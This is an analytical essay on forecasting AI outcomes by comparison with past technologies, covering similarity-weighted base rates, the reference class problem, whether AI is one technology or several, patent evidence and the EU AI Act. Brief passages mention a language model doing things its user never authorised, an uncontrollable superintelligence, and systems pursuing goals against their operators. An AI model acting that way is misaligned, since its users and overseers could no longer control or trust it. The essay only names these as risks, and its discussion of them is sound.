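# One technology or many: the unit of analysis when AI is compared with past technologies

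## How comparison with past technologies yields a forecast

Forecasting by historical comparison uses the record of older technologies to estimate what a new one will do. Forecasters apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate when a given kind of system will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Writers have likened AI to fire, the internet, aviation and, very often, nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear record for lessons about governing AI.

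Most works that compare AI with past technologies are meant to draw a policy lesson, and Hatz argues that a lesson can hold despite large differences between two technologies. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI, that is worth knowing. But a forecast is only as good as the likeness between the older technologies and the new one, because its number comes directly from what happened to the older ones.

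Forecasters call the general approach the outside view, or reference class forecasting. LessWrong's *Outside view* describes it as estimating from a class of roughly similar past cases rather than from a detailed picture of how the process will unfold. Its example is a group of Japanese students who expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. A forecaster taking the outside view would ignore the students' plans and look up when they had handed in earlier essays.

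### The five steps

Applied to technologies, the method runs as follows.

1. Choose the cases. A case is one row in the comparison table, with one set of scores and one outcome. The unit of analysis is the kind of thing that gets a row: a single invention, say, or a whole industrial revolution.
2. Score every case, including the new one, on the same list of features. This is attribute coding.
3. Measure the distance between the new case's scores and those of each past case. The past technology at the shortest distance is the nearest neighbour.
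4. Turn each distance into a weight, so that similar cases count for more.
5. Average the past outcomes, using those weights.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives a real example of the second step. He scored nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering on four features: whether the technology poses security or safety risks, whether it has both civilian and military uses, whether it is hard to compete in developing it, and whether it involves physical assets that someone can control. Nuclear technology has all four features, while encryption has only the first two. Vermeer wanted lessons for governance and did not calculate distances, but they could be calculated from his table.

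For the third step, the economists Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, in *Empirical Similarity*, use a weighted version of ordinary straight-line distance:

d = √[a₁(x₁ − z₁)² + a₂(x₂ − z₂)² + … + aₘ(xₘ − zₘ)²]

Here x and z are the scores of two cases on m attributes, and each a is the importance of one attribute. If yes counts as 1, no counts as 0 and every a is 1, nuclear technology and encryption are √2, or about 1.41, apart because they differ on two attributes. The paper offers two natural ways to turn a distance d into a weight, 1/(1 + d) and e⁻ᵈ, where e is about 2.718. Both give a weight of 1 to a case with identical scores and shrink towards zero as the distance grows.

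The fifth step produces the similarity-weighted base rate. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, propose it as a definition of probability for outcomes that either happen or do not:

P = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each w is the weight of a past case, and each y is 1 if the outcome occurred in that case and 0 if it did not. The forecast is the total weight of the cases in which the outcome occurred, divided by the total weight of all the cases.

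Suppose a new technology X scores yes on four attributes, and the table holds two past technologies. A matches X on three attributes, and it caused a disaster. B matches X on none, and it did not. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Case | Scores | Distance from X | Weight, 1/(1 + d) | Disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1, 1, 1 | – | – | unknown |
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

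The weighted outcomes sum to 0.50 and the weights sum to 0.83, so the estimate is 0.50/0.83, or 0.60. With e⁻ᵈ as the weight, it would be 0.73. Weighting A and B equally would give 0.50, the base rate, which is the share of cases in which the outcome occurred. Using only the nearest neighbour would give 1. The choice of weights alone therefore produces four different estimates from the same two cases and scores, before any disagreement about what counts as a case.

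The formula's estimate cannot fall outside the range of the values it averages. Gilboa and his co-authors imagine a database in which an outcome occurs in 10% of cases that score 1 on some attribute, 20% of those that score 2, and so on up to 40% at a score of 4. Most people would guess 50% for a new case with a score of 5, but the weighted average cannot exceed 40% because it does not extrapolate trends. Similarly, if no past technology in the table produced a given catastrophe, the estimate for AI is zero whatever the weights.

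### Evidence that the method works

Structured comparison has beaten unaided judgement in a few tests. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), experts predicted decisions in eight conflict situations. Some followed a procedure in which they listed analogies, rated how similar each was to the target situation, and matched its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived the forecast from their answers. Experts who followed the procedure were right 46% of the time, while those who did not were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

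The number of analogies also seems to matter. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer found that in private-equity investment a whole reference class did better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. They also tested a method of forecasting film revenues that weights past films by their similarity to the new one. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo recalls that the forecasts needed only a poster and a one- or two-line description, which were used to rate each film's similarity to 40 others.

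These results give the procedure some support, but the film study had two advantages that forecasts about AI lack. Films come out every week, so a researcher can check the predictions against the takings. Everyone also agrees on what counts as one film, so nobody had to decide what each of the 40 rows should represent.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster takes to be like the one in question. Any event belongs to many such classes, and the outcome may be common in one and rare in another. The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century German philosopher, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This helps unless two equally narrow classes give different frequencies or the class contains almost no cases. *The reference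 class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that versions of the difficulty arise for the main rival interpretations of probability as well as for the theory that probabilities are frequencies.

*Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a forecaster with an exceptional tournament record, shows that a single question can fit many reference classes. A forecast of how long Kim Jong Un will live could start from male life expectancy in North Korea, which is 68, or from his family, since his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The class that seems most apt, dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme, has no other members. For the effect of AI over a decade, the essay guesses that the economist Robin Hanson would pick supposedly game-changing technologies that have yet to attract much capital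 (the essay dates from 2020), while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky might pick the evolution of intelligence, greatly sped up. The essay sensibly advises consulting several classes, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give each one.

Similarity weights reduce the problem because each case counts to some degree, so nobody has to rule it in or out. Gilboa and colleagues (2009) go further and estimate the importance of each attribute from the data. They predict each past case from all the others and choose the attribute weights that minimize the squared errors. In their main example, a patient wants to know an operation's odds of success, and a hospital may have records of a great many patients. A table of a dozen technologies contains far less data, so many different weightings will fit it about equally well.

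A second obstacle is that earlier technologies shape later ones. The same paper does not consider its definition suited to the probability of a war in the Middle East, because each war changes the chances of the next. Technologies look more like wars than like operations in this respect. The internet grew out of earlier computing, and today's AI grew out of both. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* concludes that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual prediction, such as a single forecast about AI.

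### Where the unit of analysis enters

All of these remedies apply to rows that already exist. Someone has to decide what counts as a row in the first step, before anyone scores an attribute or measures a distance. In the Middle East example, if each year is a case, it is unclear how to count a war that lasts three years or a year with two wars. Gilboa and his co-authors note that "splitting and merging cases" changes the frequency of war, and with it the probability.

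Lumping means entering several kinds of AI as a single case, and splitting means entering each kind as its own case. Grain is how finely a set of technologies is divided into cases. It enters the calculation twice, once for past technologies and once for AI.

Splitting a past technology into branches can change the forecast even when every score, distance and outcome stays the same. In the example above, suppose technology B has two branches, and a second forecaster gives each branch its own row with B's scores and harmless outcome. The estimate for X drops from 0.60 to 0.43. If the forecaster splits A instead, the estimate rises to 0.75.

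Published arguments also differ in how broadly they define the unit of comparison. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, looks at the great technological advances of the last two hundred years and argues that they are reassuring because they brought no widespread job losses or social instability. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* looks at two very large cases, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and finds immense harms that can last for generations. It also reaches much further back in time and counts suffering during the transition, whatever the eventual benefit. But the choice of unit is hard to separate from the choice of which harms to count. A forecaster who treats the steam engine, the railway and the power loom as separate cases will tend to ask what each machine did, and may miss harms that came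 from all of them together.

The broadest unit of analysis is technology in general, treated as one thing with a single track record. *The technology bucket error*, an online discussion, considers whether AI is an exception to a general trend of technology being good. One contributor replies that someone could think AI has a 90% chance of being good, and so fits the trend, but still consider a 10% chance of catastrophe far too high.

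The forecast also depends on whether AI itself is counted as one technology or several. Suppose A and B stay as single rows, and a second kind of AI, Y, scores 0, 0, 0, 1. Y is close to B and far from A, so its estimate is 0.40, compared with 0.60 for X. If X and Y are combined into one case, with a half mark wherever they differ, that case is equally far from A and B. Its estimate is 0.50, which is wrong for both kinds.

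The choice of unit also affects the answer in comparisons that involve no arithmetic. Critics of the nuclear analogy object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with many uses across the economy. Hatz reports that, for this reason, scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole but accept that it could include an arms race in military applications. Vermeer studied only generative AI, which produces text, images and the like, and still found that it was not a single technology. In his view, AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor may suit rules like those for nuclear technology, while AI with minimal risks may suit rules like those for the internet.

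The comparison also depends on whether "AI" means present or future systems. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself in a repeating loop within the next 2 to 10 years, and will gain abilities that invalidate calculations about what it cannot do. An opponent who scores present-day systems and a member of that group who scores these future ones will be scoring different things, though both may label the row "AI".

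The word "AI" may be as broad as "vehicle", in which case treating AI as one technology averages things that have little in common. Splitting AI into kinds leaves each with a shorter record, or none, although a statistical compromise called partial pooling also uses the records of the other kinds when making an estimate for each one.

### Four kinds of AI

Four kinds differ enough to show what the choice does to a forecast.

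- Recommender systems choose and rank what each person sees on a website or app, such as videos, posts or products, using records of what people clicked on or bought before.
- Autonomous weapons, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without a further human decision.
- Language models are large neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and people use them to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer.
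- Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. It does not exist.

A forecaster can score the first three by observing them, but has to predict the scores for superintelligence. Superintelligence also has no history, so every outcome in its base rate has to come from another technology.

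## Whether AI is one technology or several

The four kinds belong in one row only if they count as one technology, and there is no agreed test for that. A forecaster can usefully ask whether systems share a purpose, a working principle, components, makers and ways of failing.

### Five criteria for a single technology

The first three come from the work of the economist W. Brian Arthur. Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose. Every technology also has a base principle, which is the central idea that makes it work, and components that carry out that idea. The purpose of radar is to detect distant objects. Its principle is to send out radio waves and analyse the reflections, and its components include a transmitter and a receiver.

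Arthur counts a technology as new when it does its job by a different principle. Before radar, people detected aircraft beyond the horizon by listening for them. Radar did this in a different way, so it was a new technology. James Watt's steam engine was only an improvement on Thomas Newcomen's, because it added a separate condenser without changing the principle, though Arthur notes that an improvement can matter more to the economy than an invention. Purpose and components are weaker guides to whether a technology is new. The purposes of personal computers change constantly and their components change occasionally, but they are still personal computers.

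Forecasters want to know whether one AI system's history is evidence about another's, and that depends partly on who makes the systems and how they fail. If the same companies build two kinds of AI, the same commercial pressures and safety policies affect both. If two kinds fail in the same way, an accident with one suggests that a similar accident could happen with the other.

The four kinds of AI look like four technologies when classified by purpose. A recommender system picks what to show someone, and an autonomous weapon picks what to attack. Language models have so many uses that they resemble the computer, which has no single purpose in Arthur's account. Superintelligence would have even more uses. A vaguer description of purpose can cover all four. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, note that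 many economists treat AI as a technology for better prediction and pattern recognition. A recommender predicts clicks, a language model predicts words, and the software in a weapon estimates whether an object is a target. But weather forecasts and actuarial tables are also predictions, so this description covers far more than AI.

Grouping by working principle gives a different result. Language models and most modern recommenders learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An autonomous weapon may also learn from data, but a munition that homes in on radar signals can follow fixed rules. Superintelligence is defined by what it could do, with no account of how it would work, so in Arthur's terms it is a purpose for which nobody has yet found a principle.

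Shared components are harder to use as a test of whether two systems are the same technology. Arthur points out that each component of a technology has its own purpose and is therefore a technology too, as are that component's own components, sometimes five or six layers down. Almost any two modern machines share something at a low enough layer. A washing machine and a missile both contain computer chips, but nobody would forecast one from the other. Shared components are good evidence only when the shared part carries out most of what each system does, as a neural network does in a language model.

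Google and Meta make both recommender systems and language models, and several language-model companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. Defence firms make most weapons, although they buy chips and software from some of the same suppliers.

The four kinds of AI also fail in different ways. A recommender can steer people towards harmful material, and a weapon can strike the wrong target. A language model can state falsehoods, or do something its user never authorised while carrying out a long task. People fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, and this last failure is a mild version of that. Grouping by maker or by type of failure therefore puts language models with superintelligence, while grouping by working principle puts them with recommenders. None of the five criteria groups all four kinds together unless it is so loose that it also includes much else.

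### Three meanings of "technology"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "technology". Arthur distinguishes three meanings in *The Nature of Technology*. A technology in the singular, such as the steam engine, begins as a new concept and develops as engineers modify its internal parts. A body of technologies, such as electronics, builds up around certain phenomena and components, and develops as its parts and practices change. Technology in general is the collection of all technologies, past and present, and grows as people combine old elements into new ones.

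In ordinary use, "AI" refers to a body of technologies, as "electronics" does. Language models and recommender systems are each a single technology. A table that lists AI beside the steam engine therefore compares a body of technologies with a single machine. It would be more consistent to compare AI with electronics and language models with the steam engine. Electronics has no single date of invention or characteristic accident, and a forecaster who wants either for AI as a whole will have trouble finding past cases that match.

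### General-purpose technologies

People who treat AI as one thing often call it a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies “Engines of Growth?”*, suggest the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. In their account, a general-purpose technology is used in many industries, has a lot of room for improvement, and makes research in those industries more productive as it improves.

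In a 2005 book, the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar added the requirement that a general-purpose technology be a single generic technology that people can recognise as such over its whole lifetime. Electricity meets this requirement because the technology was always used to generate and distribute current, even as engineers replaced the magneto with the dynamo and added transformers and transmission lines.

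AI as a whole is harder to count as one technology. Some AI programs follow logical rules and others learn from data, and there is no obvious single job that they all do. A chess program from the 1960s and a language model have little in common beyond the label. Neural networks that learn from data would be easier to count as one recognisable technology, and language models would be easier still.

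The same three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, later loosened the wording in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* to "a single technology, or closely related group of technologies". AI might fit this wording, but only if its kinds are closely related, which is disputed. The economists face the same choice in genetics, where other researchers had called recombinant DNA, a technique for joining fragments of DNA, a general-purpose technology. Bekar and his co-authors prefer to give that label to biotechnology as a whole, which includes recombinant DNA, because singling out one element invites unproductive arguments about which is the real general-purpose technology.

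Some writers distinguish technologies from general-purpose principles. Mechanical advantage is a principle, while knowing how to make a lever that exploits it is a technology. Learning from data looks more like a principle. If so, recommender systems and language models could be separate technologies that exploit the same principle, as levers and pulleys both exploit mechanical advantage.

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a useful category. Bekar and colleagues answer that the right level of abstraction depends on the question. Someone studying how a firm works internally needs a lot of detail, while someone studying how firms respond to prices can treat them all as simple profit-seekers. This reasoning favours treating AI as one technology for questions about electricity demand or economic growth, where the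 effects of all kinds of AI add up, and as several for questions about a particular sort of accident.

### The case for several technologies

The best-known argument for treating AI as several technologies is an analogy with transport. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, imagine a world in which "vehicle" is the only word for cars, buses, bikes and spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, they ask their car dealer when the faster models will arrive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in a passage quoted in the blog post *“AI” == “vehicle”?*, concludes that almost any claim about the abilities of vehicles in general would be true of only a small fraction of them.

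Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of two technologies under one name is generative and predictive AI. Predictive AI estimates what will happen to a person, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or how long a patient will need care. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a chatbot and a bank's loan software differ in how they work, what people use them for, who uses them and how they fail.

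Generative and predictive AI have also progressed at very different rates. In Princeton Engineering's interview *‘AI Snake Oil’*, Kapoor says that generative AI has improved impressively year after year, while predictive AI relies on decades-old tools. The book of the same name argues that many of predictive AI's flaws are permanent. Suppose three defendants have the same age, criminal record and family history, but one is remorseful, one is innocent and one intends to offend again. A program given only their age, record and family history must score all three the same, however well it is designed. A forecaster who used one trend for both kinds of AI would expect too much from predictive AI and too little from generative AI.

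This is a good argument against treating all of AI as one technology, but it doesn't show how finely to divide it. A chatbot and a loan-scoring program are about as different as two AI systems get, like a rocket and a bike among vehicles. Cars and trucks also differ, but they share engines, fuel and roads, so someone forecasting oil demand in 1920 would have done well to count them together. Bekar and colleagues list the motor vehicle, the railway and the aeroplane as separate general-purpose technologies, so their unit is smaller than "vehicle" but larger than "truck". Generative AI is itself a group, since it includes both chatbots and image generators.

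Bender (2026), a linguist, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She traces it to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. In her account, the computer scientist John McCarthy and his co-authors needed a label that would connect the diverse problems they wanted to work on and appeal to their funder. People now apply the term to systems that calculate the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend products and match photographs of faces.

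Bender argues that grouping these systems under one label is part of the marketing. A single technology that could do everything they do would seem to learn as flexibly as a person, but the systems are separate and "purpose-built", even where some have similar components. Chatbots are particularly helpful to sellers because people instinctively imagine a mind behind fluent text, and the shared label lets companies extend that impression to products that have nothing to do with chatbots.

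The commercial motive may well be real, but sellers can also profit from a sound category, so the motive doesn't show that this one is unsound. The claim that the systems are all purpose-built matters more. It fits chess programs and face-matching software well, but not language models. Bender lists machine translation as a separate technology, but the same language model can translate a letter, summarise a contract and write software.

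She answers that a language model does only one thing, which is to model how words are distributed in text, and that people mistake the results for many different abilities. She also objects that researchers have treated a large variety of test tasks as proof of generality. Even if she is right about what goes on inside the model, one product now does work that used to require several, and a forecaster has to decide how to count that.

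What counts as AI also changes over time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Spellcheckers and robot vacuum cleaners were called AI when they were new, but not once they worked reliably. Bender describes a related change during the "AI winters", when funding dried up and researchers kept working on practical problems such as speech processing, often without calling it AI. If dependable systems stop being called AI, those still called AI will look less reliable and more harmful than the full set would, because of the labeling rather than the technology itself.

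### The case for one technology

The strongest reason to treat AI as one technology is that many AI products are now built on the same foundation model, a large model that serves as the base for many different applications. Its developer trains it once, at great expense, and other firms then give it instructions, connect it to their own data and tools, or train it a little further for a particular task.

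Products built on one foundation model share the model itself, including anything it learned wrongly. This differs from an older kind of generality that Bender describes, in which researchers use one type of algorithm for many tasks but train a separate system for each.

The other kinds of AI have started to draw on language models. Google researchers reported in 2025 that they had further trained language models to recommend YouTube videos. The adapted model generates codes that stand for videos, much as an ordinary language model generates words, and it found suitable videos better than a heavily optimised system already in use. In January 2026 the social network X published the code of its system for ranking posts, which uses a neural network design adapted from the language model Grok. The US Department of Defense agreed contracts in mid-2025 worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic,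 Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which make language models.

These cases support treating AI as one technology to different degrees. The YouTube system is the best evidence, because the recommender is itself an adapted language model. At X, the recommender and the language model share a design but not necessarily anything learned in training. The defence contracts show that the same companies increasingly make both language models and military systems, but not that language models choose targets. An armed force can use a chatbot for paperwork without changing its weapons.

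When AI products share a base, their failures are less independent. In the Princeton Engineering interview, Narayanan notes that an applicant rejected by a hiring program may be rejected repeatedly, because many employers use the same vendor. Results from five employers that share a vendor therefore do not amount to five separate tests of whether the software is fair. On a larger scale, a flaw in a foundation model can reach every product built on it, so a forecaster who counts each product as an independent case will be too confident. Statistical methods for related cases can correct for this.

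Someone who treats AI as several technologies can argue that the application determines most of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that electricity is useful because it powers specific appliances. Its dangers also depend on the appliance, so accident records for electric heaters are little help in predicting accidents with electric trains. Similarly, an AI model's mistake wastes a few minutes when the model is recommending videos but could kill someone when the same model is used in a weapon.

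But some failures come from the foundation model and not the application. If a model reliably ignores certain instructions, it is likely to ignore them in more than one product. The case for treating AI as one technology is strongest for these failures, because evidence from one product is relevant to others that use the same model.

The direction of research is also a reason to treat AI as one technology. Hötte and colleagues cite several studies which contend that AI research is narrowing towards deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, at the expense of other approaches. If this continues, AI will be closer to a single technology than it was when rule-based programs and learning systems competed. A unit that was too broad for the AI of 1990 might then be reasonable for the AI of 2030, which makes it hard to cover the whole period with one row in a table.

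### What patent records show

Researchers can use patents to measure how far people agree on what AI is. Hötte and colleagues applied four methods of identifying AI patents to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. Two of the methods come from the World Intellectual Property Organization and the United States Patent and Trademark Office.

| Method | What makes a patent an AI patent | Patents found | Average yearly growth |
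|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Its text contains AI terms from a set list | 67,187 | 16% |
| Science citation | It cites at least one scientific paper on AI | 178,004 | 15% |
| WIPO | It has certain technology codes, keywords or both | 158,652 | 14% |
| USPTO | A machine-learning program, trained on examples, labels it as AI | 595,047 | 13% |

The four methods found 735,565 different patents between them, but only 10,859 appeared on all four lists. That is about 1.5% of the total, although the paper gives 1.36%. Any two lists shared at most around 20% of the patents that appeared on at least one of them.

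Some of this disagreement is about how broadly to define AI. The USPTO list is almost nine times as long as the keyword list, so even if it contained every keyword patent, the overlap between them would be only 11%. But only 16% of the patents on the shortest list appear on all the others, so the methods also differ on cases that ought to be central.

The method used to identify AI patents also changes the apparent trend. Keywords and the WIPO method show growth in AI patents speeding up in the last years of the data, while science citations and the USPTO method show it slowing down, even though all four were applied to the same patent office's records.

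All four lists nevertheless show signs of a general-purpose technology, including use in a wide range of fields. The researchers measured this with a generality index:

G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²)

Each s is the share of later citations that come from one technological field. G is 0 if every citation comes from a single field and 0.75 if citations come equally from four fields. The keyword patents scored 0.76 across broad fields, and the USPTO patents scored 0.68.

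These scores can't show that AI is a single technology, because the index is calculated for a whole list of patents. If four patents are each cited in only one field, and each in a different field, the list scores 0.75 even though none of the patents is general. All US patents together, which nobody considers one technology, score higher than any of the four AI lists.

The researchers guard against a related problem by also counting how many fields cite the average patent. AI patents identified by keyword are cited by an average of 2.15 broad fields, compared with 1.68 for all USPTO patents. This is better evidence of wide usefulness because it concerns individual inventions, but it doesn't show whether those inventions belong to one technology or to several useful ones.

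The US patent office treats AI as a set of parts. USPTO's *Inventing AI* (2020) found the standard American definition of AI too unspecific for sorting patents, so it defined AI as one or more of eight component technologies:

- planning and control
- knowledge processing
- computer vision
- machine learning
- AI hardware
- natural language processing
- speech
- evolutionary computation, which improves a design by varying it and keeping the best versions

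A patent can belong to more than one of the patent office's eight components. None of these components matches any of the four kinds of AI. An autonomous weapon might combine vision, hardware and planning, while a language model combines machine learning, natural language processing and hardware. The office divides AI by technique and function, but the four kinds mostly reflect what people use it for. Both divisions are reasonable, but a forecaster who took the number of cases from the office's components and the harms from the four kinds would be mixing two units of analysis.

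AI's components have spread at different rates. By 2018, AI patents appeared in more than 42% of the patent office's technology subclasses, up from about 9% in 1976. Planning/control and knowledge processing spread fastest, while speech, natural language processing and evolutionary computation had reached only about 10% of subclasses. These figures predate today's language models, which have made natural language processing one of the most prominent parts of AI. A forecaster who extended each component's trend in 2018 would probably have missed the rise of natural language processing.

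Other components moved together. Patent applications in machine learning and computer vision rose sharply after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and applications for AI hardware rose with them. One advance apparently affected all three components, as one would expect if they were closely related. USPTO thinks the pattern of spread suggests that the components depend on one another, but says that explaining it will take more research. The office has kept its eight categories, and its *The Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers* extends them to documents published up to 2023.

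### Two units in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models, so it does not use a single unit of analysis.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition is broad, and the duties the Act imposes depend mainly on how a system is used. For example, the Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but not ordinary video recommendation, although software for the two may use similar technology.

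Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. The company that provides the model has duties regardless of how its customers use it. These duties are heavier for models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to do so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The first draft, from 2021, had no category for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one once it became clear that many products could be built on a single model.

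The Act's two units, systems and general-purpose models, cover the four kinds of AI unevenly. Recommenders are systems. A language model is a general-purpose model, and the chatbot built on it is a system. Weapons fall outside the Act, which exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Act has no category for superintelligence, though its rules for general-purpose models would presumably apply first.

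A law can regulate both an AI model and a product built on it, because it can give one company duties for the model and another company duties for the product. But if a table comparing technologies has separate rows for a language model and a chatbot built on that model, an accident involving the chatbot may be counted twice. The forecaster has to choose one level or adjust for the overlap.

### "Technology" as a reference class

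The objection that "AI" is too broad a unit applies even more to "technology". Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that technology is not one kind of thing, so its overall record can't predict what AI will do. She is responding to a claim that people worried about AI often hear, that everyone thinks their own time is different and technology has always turned out well. A plough, a butterfly hair clip and a computer virus are all technologies, but what they have in common is too abstract to show whether the next one will be good or bad.

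Definitions of "technology" support her. *Defining "Technology"* (2014) collects more than a dozen, including the investor Peter Thiel's, that "any new and better way of doing things is technology". That definition counts only improvements as technology, so technology's good record follows from the definition and isn't evidence about anything. A more neutral definition from the sociologist Read Bain, also in the collection, lists both weapons and housing.

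Elmore also notes that people who praise the record of technology tend to leave out chemical and nuclear weapons, as if weapons were a separate category, which improves the record they use to forecast AI's effects. She thinks one could just as accurately call AI a weapon or, if it comes to match human abilities, an alien mind, and these labels suggest quite different forecasts. She recommends comparing AI with much narrower classes chosen to fit the question, such as other machine-learning models for a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

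The broad class has a reasonable defence. It contains thousands of cases, while "alien minds" contains none, and a forecaster who knows almost nothing about a new invention needs a starting point. Specific evidence can also override a general presumption in favour of new technology, much as most people think lying is wrong but allow exceptions.

Having many past cases helps only if they are informative about the one in question. A thousand cases like hair clips and ploughs add almost nothing to an estimate of what an autonomous weapon will do, and they can make a poor estimate look precise. For AI, the presumption also has to be set aside quite early, because nearly every technology in the class lacks the features that worry people, such as a system pursuing a goal against its operators' wishes.

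## How four kinds of AI score on the same attributes

To compare the four kinds of AI with older technologies, or with each other, a forecaster has to score them all on the same attributes. Six attributes are enough to show how much the kinds differ. The first table sets cut-offs for "low", "medium" and "high", because these labels mean little without them.

| Attribute | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
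| Worst plausible harm from one failure | No deaths | A few deaths, or a partial role in more | A hundred deaths or more |
| Breadth of use | One industry | One job in many industries | Many jobs in many industries |
| Cost to build at the frontier | Under $10 million | $10–100 million | Over $100 million |
| Speed of spread (time for a new version to reach most users) | Years | Months | Days or weeks |
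| Freedom to act without a human step | A person approves or carries out each action | The system acts unless a person stops it | The system acts with no human involvement |
| Visibility of failures | Only research reveals them | A careful checker can find them | Bystanders can see them |

Each existing kind of AI gets the score of the most advanced version that people already use. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and another coder would change several scores.

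| Attribute | Recommender systems | Autonomous weapons | Language models | Superintelligence (argued) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | Medium | High | High | High |
| Breadth of use | Medium | Low | High | High |
| Cost at the frontier | High | Medium | High | High |
| Speed of spread | High | Medium | High | High |
| Freedom to act | High | High | High | High |
| Visibility of failures | Low | High | Medium | Low |

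### Evidence for the three existing kinds

The harm scores depend on how much the system is to blame. In April 2025 a Kenyan court ruled that it could hear a lawsuit claiming that Facebook's recommendations had spread posts that led to killings in Ethiopia. Even if the claim is right, people did the killing and the recommendations were one cause among several, so recommenders score medium.

An autonomous weapon can kill directly. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. An air-defence system set to fire automatically could make the same mistake.

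Language models score high on harm because they might help someone cause it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. People would have to carry out an attack here too, but they might be unable to do it without the model's help. This is the most debatable of the three harm scores.

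Breadth is easier to judge. Armed forces are almost the only users of autonomous weapons. Recommenders work in shops, news, music, video and advertising, but they do the same job in each. For language models, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that nearly 80% of conversations were for practical advice, looking things up or writing, and each of those covers many different tasks.

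Costs are partly estimated, because companies rarely publish them. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated that Meta spent about $170 million training a language model it released in 2024. Meta said in November 2025 that it had trained its main ad-recommendation model at the scale of a language model, which suggests a similar cost.

The category "autonomous weapons" itself combines technologies with very different development costs. Auterion, which makes drone software, raised $130 million in September 2025 to fund all its work, so a single guidance system probably costs tens of millions to develop. But the US Air Force has budgeted billions for uncrewed fighter aircraft, and a coder who treated those as the frontier would give weapons a high score on development cost.

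Software spreads faster than hardware. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it switched ChatGPT users to the new model almost at once. A company that runs a recommender can change everyone's feed just as quickly. Weapons take longer because they have to be manufactured. In July 2025 Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits for drones by the end of the year, which is fast for a weapon.

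All three existing kinds score high for freedom to act. Weapons do so by definition, although an operator still picks the target for Auterion's kits and the software flies only the last stretch. Nobody could approve every item a large recommender shows, since Meta counted more than 3.5 billion people using its apps each day in September 2025. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model for a spying campaign in which the model did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign.

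Visibility varies much more. A strike on the wrong target leaves casualties and wreckage, even if nobody can tell whether the software or its operator made the mistake. But a language model's errors can look like good work. The consulting firm Deloitte used a language model for a report to the Australian government, which published it before an academic noticed that the report cited works that do not exist. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee.

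A recommender's effects can be even harder to see. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues changed how many hostile political posts 1,256 volunteers saw on X over ten days. This moved their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Few people would notice such a small change in themselves, but it could matter across millions of users.

The existing kinds differ most on breadth and visibility, where one scores low, one medium and one high. They agree only on freedom to act, and that agreement doesn't mean much, because the same score covers both choosing a video and firing at a person.

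### Where the scores for superintelligence come from

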